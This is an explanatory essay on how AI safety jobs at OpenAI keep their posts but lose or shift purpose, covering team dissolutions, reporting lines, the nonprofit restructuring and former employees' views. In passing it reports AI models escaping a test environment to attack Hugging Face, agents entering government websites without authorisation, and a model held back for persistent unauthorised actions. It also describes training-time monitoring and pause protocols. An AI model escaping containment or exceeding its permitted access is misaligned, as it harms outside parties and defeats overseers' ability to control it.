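# When an AI safety job survives but its purpose changes

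## What does it mean for a job to survive while its purpose changes?

In September 2024 OpenAI set up a mission alignment team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. By February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

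The seven still had jobs, but the reason for employing them may have changed. A safety role is a paid job whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI systems. Some people in these roles test new models for dangerous abilities before release, while others write policy or study why models misbehave. A safety role can outlast its purpose when the company restructures or turns to commercial goals, or when a government decides that its institute should do something else.

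People could disagree about whether the mission alignment team's purpose changed. Çıtak (2026) reported for the technology site Dataconomy that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the group would do similar work in its new roles. By that account, the work would continue even though OpenAI had disbanded the team. But someone who joined to work on the mission full-time, alongside colleagues doing the same, could reasonably feel that they had lost something.

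### The employers

Most of the public evidence concerns five employers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, makes the Claude models and is also a public benefit corporation. Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Google, an ordinary shareholder-owned business. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models. The US Commerce Department has a similar testing body, also first called the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

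A company's legal form gives limited protection to the purpose of an employee's job. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its public purpose, but the law does not fix how much weight they give it. The board can also keep that purpose in the charter while reorganising the people who work on it.

### How this differs from a layoff, a closure or a change of priorities

When only the purpose of a job changes, the employee keeps the post and the salary. There may be no letter or date to mark the change, so two colleagues can disagree about whether anything has happened. A layoff, by contrast, ends the post and the salary on a set date, so nobody disputes that it happened, and a closure ends the work as well.

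A change of purpose can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of priorities. Suppose a team has been testing whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, and its managers ask it to test their hacking abilities instead because new models have become good at it. The team is still looking for danger on the public's behalf. Now suppose the managers ask the same people to find out which of the model's refusals annoy paying customers. The skills, software and job titles may all carry over, but the work is no longer done for the public. Many real cases fall between these two, partly because an employer can describe almost any redirection as a new priority.

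### Four things that can change while the post remains

The most visible sign of a job's purpose is the stated mission, as when the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its AI institute in February 2025. Wording alone is weak evidence, because an organisation's wording and its work often change at different times. *Anchors Aweigh*, a 2019 paper by Grimes, Williams and Zhao on how organisations come to act out of character, uses Google as an example. Google set out to organise the world's information, then went into robotics, health and biotechnology under the same mission statement. Its co-founder Larry Page did not suggest that the company had outgrown the statement until fourteen years after the launch, so an employee who watched only the wording would have noticed the change very late.

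A team's place in the hierarchy can change too, and with it the team's power to stop a decision. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). A month later, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described the Preparedness team as broken up, though OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team. A tester who objects to a release can easily reach the chief executive through a manager who reports directly to them, but if the manager reports to the person who wants the release, someone has to bypass that person. The new arrangement can still work better day to day, since it puts the testers next to the engineers who can fix the fault.

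A job's purpose can also change when the company uses its results differently. For example, a tester might score each new model on how much it would help an amateur make a pathogen. One year, a bad score delays the release. The next year, the company sets the release date before it sees the score, then prints the score in a brochure for corporate customers. The tester runs the same test both years and might not learn of the change for months.

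A job's purpose can also change when the rules on publishing do. A researcher who used to post findings about flaws in current models might now need the product side's approval. Some limits are sensible, since a paper on how a model assists with weapons could itself help someone build them. But if the researcher took the job so that regulators and rival laboratories could learn from the work, an unpublished result serves that purpose much less well. It also does little for the researcher's reputation with future employers.

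These can change independently, even in opposite directions. A team might gain the power to delay a release in the same month that it loses the right to publish, and its members could reasonably disagree about whether the job had improved.

### What the employee thought the bargain was

None of the four need appear in a written contract. Researchers use the term "psychological contract" for what an employee believes the employer has promised beyond the written terms. The management scholar Chris Argyris introduced the term in 1960, and the organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau developed its modern form from 1989. Rousseau traced her version partly to a meeting with a law professor who had written about how a relationship can come to surround a formal agreement. In an interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *Denise Rousseau on understanding the psychological contract*, she also described an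 "anticipatory" contract, the beliefs people hold before they join about what they will owe and be owed. A company that recruits with a mission statement encourages such beliefs.

The contract exists only in the employee's mind, so an employer can break it without knowing, or without believing it had made a promise. A researcher can sincerely feel betrayed while a manager sincerely denies breaking a promise, and an outsider can't learn much from either about what the company actually agreed to do.

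For years researchers sorted the promises in these contracts into two kinds, which Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2022) describe in *Serving the cause when my organization does not*. Transactional promises concern economic and fairly short-term matters such as fair pay, while relational promises concern longer-term benefits such as job security, career development and support for well-being. In both kinds, it is the employee who gains if the employer keeps its word and suffers if it doesn't.

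In 2003, Thompson and Bunderson's *Violations of principle* proposed that an employer can also offer employees "ideological currency", a credible commitment to a cause, in partial exchange for their work. This currency is unusual because its main beneficiary is a third party. Deng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that stops caring about public health. The community bears the loss, while the doctors' own terms of employment may be unchanged. Their other examples include journalists whose newspaper no longer acts as a public watchdog and zookeepers whose managers care only about profit.

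A safety researcher can have full pay, a fair manager and good prospects, and still experience a breach. Thompson and Bunderson argue that this hurts because the cause is part of how such people see themselves, so an employer that abandons it threatens their self-concept even if they lose nothing materially. A bonus doesn't repair that harm and may make it worse.

People also seem to react differently to a breach of the cause than to a breach over pay or security, after which employees tend to do less or retaliate. Deng and colleagues studied 362 medical professionals and 129 of their supervisors in a hospital setting. They found that staff who perceived a breach of the cause brooded over it, reaffirmed their own values at work, and then took more initiative in serving patients and improving their skills. This pattern was stronger among staff who identified closely with their profession.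 If safety staff behave in the same way, a manager who watches for falling effort will see nothing wrong. The comparison is limited, though, because a doctor can make up for a hospital's indifference with the next patient, while a researcher who has lost access to a model, or to the meeting where people decide on its release, may have no similar way to compensate.

The cause also matters more in some occupations than in others. *A multi method study of the ideologically infused psychological contract* compared 300 medical staff in the UK with around 150 bankers. The medical staff tended to have higher job satisfaction, well-being and engagement when their employer kept its commitment to a cause, but this link was weaker among the bankers. AI safety staff might resemble either group, and a company could easily employ some of each. Psychological contract theory is also unfinished. Diehl, Kevätsalo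 and Coyle-Shapiro (2026) reviewed the research in *Psychological contracts with purpose* and found little consensus on how to build purpose into the theory.

### Mission drift

The psychological contract describes the change from the employee's point of view. Management scholars who look at the whole organisation call it mission drift, but they disagree on what the term means.

Much of the discussion grew out of microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Some lenders began to make larger loans to wealthier borrowers, and in 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for pioneering microfinance, accused several of them of drifting towards profit. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) continues this tradition by examining hybrids, organisations that combine a charity's aims with a business's methods. It treats drift, the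 loss of the social goal, as a failure that a governing board should prevent by ranking and reconciling the two sets of goals. *Beyond shareholder value maximization* (2022), which Battilana co-wrote, describes the danger as losing sight of social goals in the quest for survival and efficiency.

Ebrahim and colleagues distinguished two types of hybrid organization, and the distinction fits AI companies rather well. As Wolf and Mair (2019) explain it, a differentiated hybrid runs separate activities for profit and for its mission, while an integrated hybrid pursues both through a single activity. A company that sells a chatbot and uses the income to pay for a separate safety team looks like the differentiated type. Folding that team into research moves the company towards the integrated type and raises the question of whether the single activity still serves both profit and the mission once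 nobody works on the mission alone.

Grimes and colleagues instead define drift as a discontinuity that outside audiences perceive between what an organisation does and its image, meaning what those audiences take to be central and distinctive about it. By this definition, any organisation can drift, including one with no social purpose, but only if somebody notices. Drift need not be bad, because audiences judge separately whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding to a changing world, and it can do poorly on the first and well on the second.

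Grimes and colleagues also explain how this happens. Customers, regulators, investors and staff hold competing values, which push an organisation into acting inconsistently. How deep the change goes has a U-shaped relationship with money. An organisation short of funds changes its core business to suit whoever can pay, while one with a great surplus grows undisciplined and experiments with its core. One with about enough tends to leave the core alone and adjust the edges. Large AI companies don't fit neatly into this account, since they raise enormous sums but depend on the people who supply them. Grimes and colleagues draw on earlier studies and company histories, such as those of Netflix and General Motors, and present their argument as a set of propositions, which they did not test.

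The difference between the definitions has practical consequences for an employee. Grimes and colleagues predict that outsiders will forgive a change more readily if leaders coordinate and announce it, because it then looks like an intended extension of the mission. Their prediction is about appearances, so a company could redirect its safety staff skilfully, satisfy every outside audience, and still have abandoned its social goal, which is the outcome that worried Ebrahim and colleagues. Clumsy communication can also make a harmless reorganisation look like a betrayal.

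*From mission drift to practice drift* defines drift more narrowly, as a process that the people inside a social enterprise do not intend, notice or want. By that definition, a minister who openly gives an institute a new remit (the work it is officially assigned) has not caused drift, because the change was deliberate.

The term "mission drift" suggests that an organisation was in the right place to begin with. *Why mission drift can sometimes be a good thing* (Grimes, 2019) acknowledges that the term has a bad connotation and that people use it to accuse companies of betraying their values. But founders can get a mission wrong, for example by writing it before they know what the technology will do, or by giving a team a remit that another body could carry out better. In what follows, mission drift means only a lasting gap between the purpose an organisation gave its staff and what it now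 does. The gap may be deliberate or accidental, and it may be an improvement. A month in which everyone drops their own work to help with a launch is too short to count.

### What the employee can do about it

Unlike an employee who is laid off, one whose job changes purpose can decide whether to stay. The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished exit, which here means resigning, from voice, which means objecting from the inside. A threat to resign can strengthen an objection, but a person who has resigned can no longer object from the inside. Neither term quite describes what the hospital staff did when they worked harder for their patients.

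Employees also lose something by leaving, and at AI companies much of that loss comes from vesting, the schedule on which shares promised to an employee become theirs. If an employer promises 4,000 shares in equal parts over four years, an employee who resigns after two years would normally keep 2,000 and forfeit the rest, whatever their reason for leaving.

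## How did OpenAI's safety teams change while their staff stayed employed?

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on the dangers or social effects of AI and placed its safety staff under an executive who is also responsible for research. It reorganized a fourth team so thoroughly that the Financial Times reported its closure. Each time, the staff who remained moved to other teams or kept working under new managers.

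### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control artificial superintelligence, which Fortune (2024) described as AI more capable than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

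That promise based the team's share on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power later tripled, the team could receive everything it was promised and still have less than 7% of the new total. Researchers need computing power to try their ideas on large models, so a manager who allocates less of it changes what they can do without changing anyone's position or pay.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, then reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's broader research. The remaining researchers could still study alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, but they no longer had their own leaders or a separate claim on computing power.

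As co-leader, Leike was well placed to know how much computing power the team received, but less so to judge whether the company had divided it badly, since the products Leike complained about needed the same machines and brought in the money to buy more. Staff continued to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. That estimate includes people outside the Superalignment team.

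### The economic research team, 2025

OpenAI kept its economic research team and, by the company's account, only widened its scope. The team studies how AI affects work and the economy. Part of its work came from AGI Readiness, a policy team that OpenAI disbanded in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the economic researchers in AGI Readiness would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

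In December 2025 WIRED reported that the team had become less free to publish. Four anonymous sources said OpenAI had grown more guarded about research on how AI might harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September after concluding it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. His parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

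The claim grew stronger as other outlets retold the story. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* turned Cunningham's message into a claim that the team was already more or less an advocacy arm. WIRED's version is safer to rely on, because a team can feel a tension between two roles and still publish good work. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED and now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

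Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered these concerns in an internal memo after Cunningham left. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects but also "build the solutions", because it was releasing the technology and people would expect it to take responsibility for the results. This is reasonable, since if OpenAI publishes a forecast that its products will put many people out of work, the public will want to know what it plans to do about that.

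But Kwon's principle could change a researcher's job a good deal. Suppose the team finds that AI is reducing the hiring of young office workers, and nobody has a good remedy. If the team can't publish until there is a solution, the paper may be delayed for years without anyone forbidding the topic, though a government would probably want the finding early. Gizmodo also noted that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is well known for managing political and public relations crises. The economists would know, without being told, that a paper on job losses would make Lehane's work harder.

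Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may well be right, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the team is publishing selectively. For that, they would need to see the unpublished drafts.

### Mission Alignment, February 2026

People described the mission alignment team's task in different ways, so it is harder to say what OpenAI lost by disbanding it. OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix. The headline of TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* described it as focused on "safe" and "trustworthy" AI development. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the team's seven employees were closer to communications staff than to testers, and the company's ability to find dangerous faults in its models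 barely changed. But OpenAI broke up a group whose job included asking whether the company was keeping to its mission if TechCrunch's description is the accurate one.

The spokesperson told TechCrunch that the staff were doing similar work and called the change a routine reorganisation, but could not say where in the company they had gone. The spokesperson may not have had the list to hand, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the work is similar without knowing what the new jobs are.

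Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, in September 2024. Platformer pointed out that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior researchers said they were leaving the same day. The team lasted about sixteen months. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, to study how the world will change in response to AI, and has since left the company. It was unclear when OpenAI announced the new title whether he would have any staff. A chief futurist can do useful research but has no obvious standing to object to a product.

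### New leadership for safety, July 2026

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected many more people. Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His job had covered alignment work and tests for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

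None of this required a safety researcher to change desks or projects, but Glaese would now have to argue both sides whenever safety work threatened to slow research. Glaese might still be more willing to listen than a separate safety executive, and would know more about the models than a sales executive.

### Preparedness, July 2026

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to work out whether its models could cause a catastrophe and to design ways of containing them. The team's work contributed to the company's published safety framework, which sets out the risks OpenAI tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger.

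On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, several of the company's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the report, OpenAI said the change was part of streamlining before a public share sale, and gave responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams.

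The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), adding that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, which it understood to be the only change to the team. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

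The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both say that senior people inside existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, and The Next Web treated this as undisputed. OpenAI said that these leaders report to Jain, and nobody has contradicted it. No one seems to have lost a job, although Engadget's original story mentioned staff cuts.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. The Financial Times seems to have meant roughly a group of people with a common manager, budget and list of tasks. If a team is instead everyone who does a certain kind of work, OpenAI could lose its head of preparedness, divide the work by subject and truthfully say that the team remained. OpenAI's statement named no successor to Scandinaro. The company's denial is fair if Jain now runs the group directly and brings its members together each week, but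 the Financial Times was closer to the truth if they meet only when a release is due. The published accounts don't settle which is the case.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that the company's Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But a framework can stay in force while fewer people work on it or they have less time for it.

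### What happens when a company splits a central safety team

Even an intact Preparedness team could not have blocked a release by itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Splitting up the testers doesn't change these formal powers, but it can affect what information reaches the people who hold them.

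The most obvious harm is to the company's overview of risk. Suppose a new model is somewhat better than the last one at finding holes in software and at working for hours without supervision. The person responsible for cyber risk sees a modest rise that stays below the limit, and so does the colleague responsible for self-improvement. Neither has a reason to raise the alarm. But a model that can find a hole and then work for hours at getting through it may be much more dangerous than either result suggests, and a team that ran both tests would be more likely to notice.

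Small doubts also get lost if nobody combines them. Suppose OpenAI would delay a release if the chance of a serious problem were above 20%, and the leads for three kinds of risk each estimate a 10% chance in their own area. All three would approve the release. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious problem is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%, so OpenAI should delay. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could easily calculate this if the leads reported their estimates, but not if they reported only their approvals.

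Some risks might have nobody responsible for them. The governance framework that OpenAI published in May covers harmful manipulation as well as cyber attacks and weapons, but the spokesperson's list of research leaders in August did not include one for manipulation. Perhaps someone does have that job and the spokesperson left them out for brevity. The head of a central team is responsible for any risk that nobody else has picked up.

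A tester's independence depends largely on who decides the tester's pay, workload and promotion. The manager of a separate testing team has little to gain from an early release. A tester inside a research team may answer to someone whose targets depend on the launch, and may start to word findings more gently without being asked. OpenAI's arrangement falls between the two. The leads report to Jain, so they still have a manager whose job is safety, but Jain's teams come under Glaese, who must also deliver research. When research and safety conflict, Glaese has to decide what to do, and a tester two levels down may never learn how the conflict was resolved.

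Delaying a release takes time as well as rank. Somebody has to raise a problem early, keep asking about it after the engineers say they have fixed it, and insist on testing the model again. In a central team, that can be most of one person's job. A lead who also runs a research programme has to fit it around other deadlines, and it takes time away from that research. Executives can also deal with objections from separate leads one at a time. They might give the biology lead a better filter and promise the cyber lead a fix next month, whereas a head of preparedness could have told them the model was not ready.

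### The case for embedding safety staff

There is a good argument that this gives central teams too much credit. A team that tests finished models finds faults when they are hardest to fix, often with a release date already set. Someone working beside the engineers during training can tell them that the model is learning to cheat on its tasks, and they can change the rewards that afternoon. Embedded staff also learn about plans earlier, and engineers may find it harder to dismiss a colleague who understands their work than a distant reviewer.

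OpenAI's own history partly supports the argument. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, but by Leike's account it still lost out to the products. Central teams also did not guarantee that anyone had an overview. In 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months, and quoted a former employee who "could never really tell what we had promised", or who was doing the work. That is only one anonymous recollection, but it comes from a time when OpenAI undisputedly had a Preparedness team. The attack on Hugging Face also happened before the team's alleged break-up, so having the team did not prevent it.

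The new arrangement soon produced some results. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, the same day as the denial about Preparedness. The company said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyber attacks.

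The same document set out a new way to stop a model during training. An automated system monitors the model and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is more than the old Preparedness team could usually have hoped for. A team that reviewed models only before release also could not have acted within half an hour. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers, more than a company would need if it only wanted to look careful.

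On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), from the Associated Press, reported that OpenAI was delaying the release because its researchers had raised concerns, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) said the company would not release it. Both reports were partly right, since OpenAI shelved that version and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

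This is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff kept their influence. Less than three months after the merger with research, researchers raised a concern about a flagship model, the head of safety publicly backed them, and the company gave up a release. Customers pay for persistence, so the decision presumably cost the company money. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. If OpenAI holds itself to that, its safety staff will have a say much earlier than they did when they tested finished models.

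But the Astra decision is a weak test of what happened to Preparedness. Jain described a model acting without permission, which is an alignment problem, and OpenAI's alignment researchers had always worked closely with its engineers. A gradual rise in a model's ability to help with a biological weapon would have tested the new arrangement better, because OpenAI gave that subject its own lead and people could easily miss how it combined with other risks. OpenAI was also under a good deal of outside pressure. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. In that position, OpenAI might have held the model back however its safety staff were organised.

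OpenAI gave a fuller account of its new methods on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It keeps models in sealed-off environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them. After release, it guards against misuse by the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that the company now monitors all internal use of models with tools, because the Hugging Face incident had shown that sealed-off environments were not enough.

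Embedding suits this kind of work because someone has to build the monitoring into the training system and keep it running when the engineers change something, which a separate team would struggle to do. It is much less clear that the same people should also judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a release, since they would be assessing their own work. A company could embed the people who build the safeguards and keep a small central team to judge them. OpenAI may already have something close to this in Jain's office and the Safety Advisory Group, depending on how many people there have time to check what the leads send them.

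The Astra case also did not show who would win if safety staff and executives disagreed. Altman was already calling for the industry to slow down in September, so Jain had no known opponent at the top of the company. Executives can still reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, as they could when the Preparedness team had a head. An employee deciding whether to stay would learn more from how the company handled a release that Altman wanted and Jain opposed.

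## What do restructurings, share sales and military customers change for safety staff?

If Altman and Jain disagreed about a release, the final decision could fall to a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The committee can halt a release, and the company's directors are not allowed to weigh profits against safety. OpenAI accepted these terms in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The terms bind the people at the top of the company. A restructuring, share sale or military contract takes longer to affect an individual tester's job, and many of the steps in between are not legally binding.

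### From a company's charter to one person's job

A company states its legal purpose in its certificate of incorporation, often called its charter. The charter binds the company, and changing it takes formal votes. But most purposes are broad enough to allow almost any work. A company that exists to make AI benefit humanity can plausibly say that testing models for dangerous abilities and selling a cheaper chatbot both serve its purpose.

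Directors of a public benefit corporation are legally required to weigh its public benefit purpose, but few people can enforce that duty. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares to sue over how directors weighed it. At a company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. Once a company lists its shares, $2 million of stock is enough, so a few long-serving employees could bring a case together. They would probably lose, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment might approve.

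Investors' contracts are easier to enforce. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would have become debt unless it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). When it did restructure, it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), and it needs a great deal of revenue to pay for that. Investors' other hopes, such as faster growth, aren't contractual, but executives who will soon need more money have good reason to listen.

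Executives have the authority to set budgets and targets. Suppose a chief executive brings a launch forward to meet a revenue target, and the head of research gives most of the available chips to training. A tester who used to have six weeks with each new model now has two. Nobody has broken the charter, a director's duty or an investor's contract. The tester has the same title and salary but can no longer run the slow experiments that find well-hidden faults.

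A team's remit is usually the easiest part of a job to change, since a manager can rewrite it in an email. Employment contracts generally fix pay more firmly than the purpose of the work, and California law presumes that an employer can end a job at any time.

Published safety frameworks are an exception. Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a company that breaks its own framework can face penalties, so somebody has to do the work it promised. This gives some safety jobs legal backing, but the company writes the framework and can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that OpenAI did this in the governance framework it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The older Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the newer one it "may"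 seek outside input. The newer framework also largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. A tester whose work appears only in the older document has much weaker legal support.

### What OpenAI's conversion changed

OpenAI had run its business since 2019 through a for-profit subsidiary controlled by its original nonprofit. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also conducted one. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal to end nonprofit control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October.

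The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Gioino confuses ownership with control in describing the Foundation as having ceded 74% of its control.

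On safety and security issues, the same agreement requires the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If a two-month delay would cost $500 million in sales, they must ignore that loss. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation.

Much depends on what the board counts as a safety and security issue. It can justify a cut to the testing budget by the money saved if it treats the cut as ordinary financial planning, but not if it treats it as a safety decision. Most restructurings affect safety staff through decisions of this kind. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it draws the line.

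The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or stop a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this power among the conditions of Jennings's decision not to object. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

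Critics doubted that the Foundation would use these powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

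Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is a partial answer to Weissman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. It is hard to judge how much the requests affected the company without knowing which models were delayed or for how long. But they are evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is sent.

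The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The California agreement entitles the Foundation to use the company's staff for free, and lets the Foundation's board settle any dispute about how much help it reasonably needs. That could create a new kind of safety role, in which a company employee checks the company on the nonprofit's behalf. OpenAI hasn't announced any such jobs.

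The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on what the company's safety staff tell it. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can happen below the committee's level. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The duty to consider only the mission applies to directors, who can't act on an incident they haven't heard about. It is not publicly known whether the committee was told.

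The overlap between the two boards makes independent oversight harder. California required that, within a year of the conversion, the Foundation have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on its board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he did not endorse the company. According to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

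The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. At the end of 2025, its holdings were worth $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a safety delay took 1% off the company's value, the equity alone would lose about $1.4 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented the link as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more money the Foundation will have for philanthropy. That is true, but the link also gives the Foundation a reason to dislike delays, which its directors must set aside when they decide on safety.

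None of the 28 paragraphs of the California agreement guarantees the existence, size or computing power of a safety team. Employees are not parties to the agreement, though one who thinks OpenAI has broken it can tell the attorney general. OpenAI broke up two safety teams before the conversion and reorganised others afterwards, but nobody has shown that the conversion caused the later changes. The conversion changed the rules for directors and may have changed the pressures on everyone below them, but there is no public evidence that it changed any particular safety role.

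### What the former employees thought OpenAI had promised

In April 2025, while OpenAI's plans were still in dispute, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Most had worked in safety or policy. According to NBC San Diego, they had been at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, and their main argument was that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role.

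The brief is unusually direct evidence of a psychological contract at an AI company. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that the former employees said the nonprofit structure had been central to their decision to join. They also recalled that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people and that the subject came up again at a company-wide meeting in 2020, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). They argued that removing that control would breach the trust of employees and donors who had relied on it. This is close to what Thompson and Bunderson called ideological currency.

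Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further and called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic people, in a declaration described in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The OpenAI Charter is a set of published principles, separate from the certificate of incorporation. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but also had a large part of their life savings in OpenAI shares and stood to lose money if Musk won, which makes a financial motive less likely.

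OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It said that the nonprofit would remain and the mission would stay the same, and pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. This was a fair point about legal form, but the brief was mainly about who would control the company. The judge refused to accept the brief because it contained factual claims that did not help with the legal questions then before the court, and did not decide whether those claims were true.

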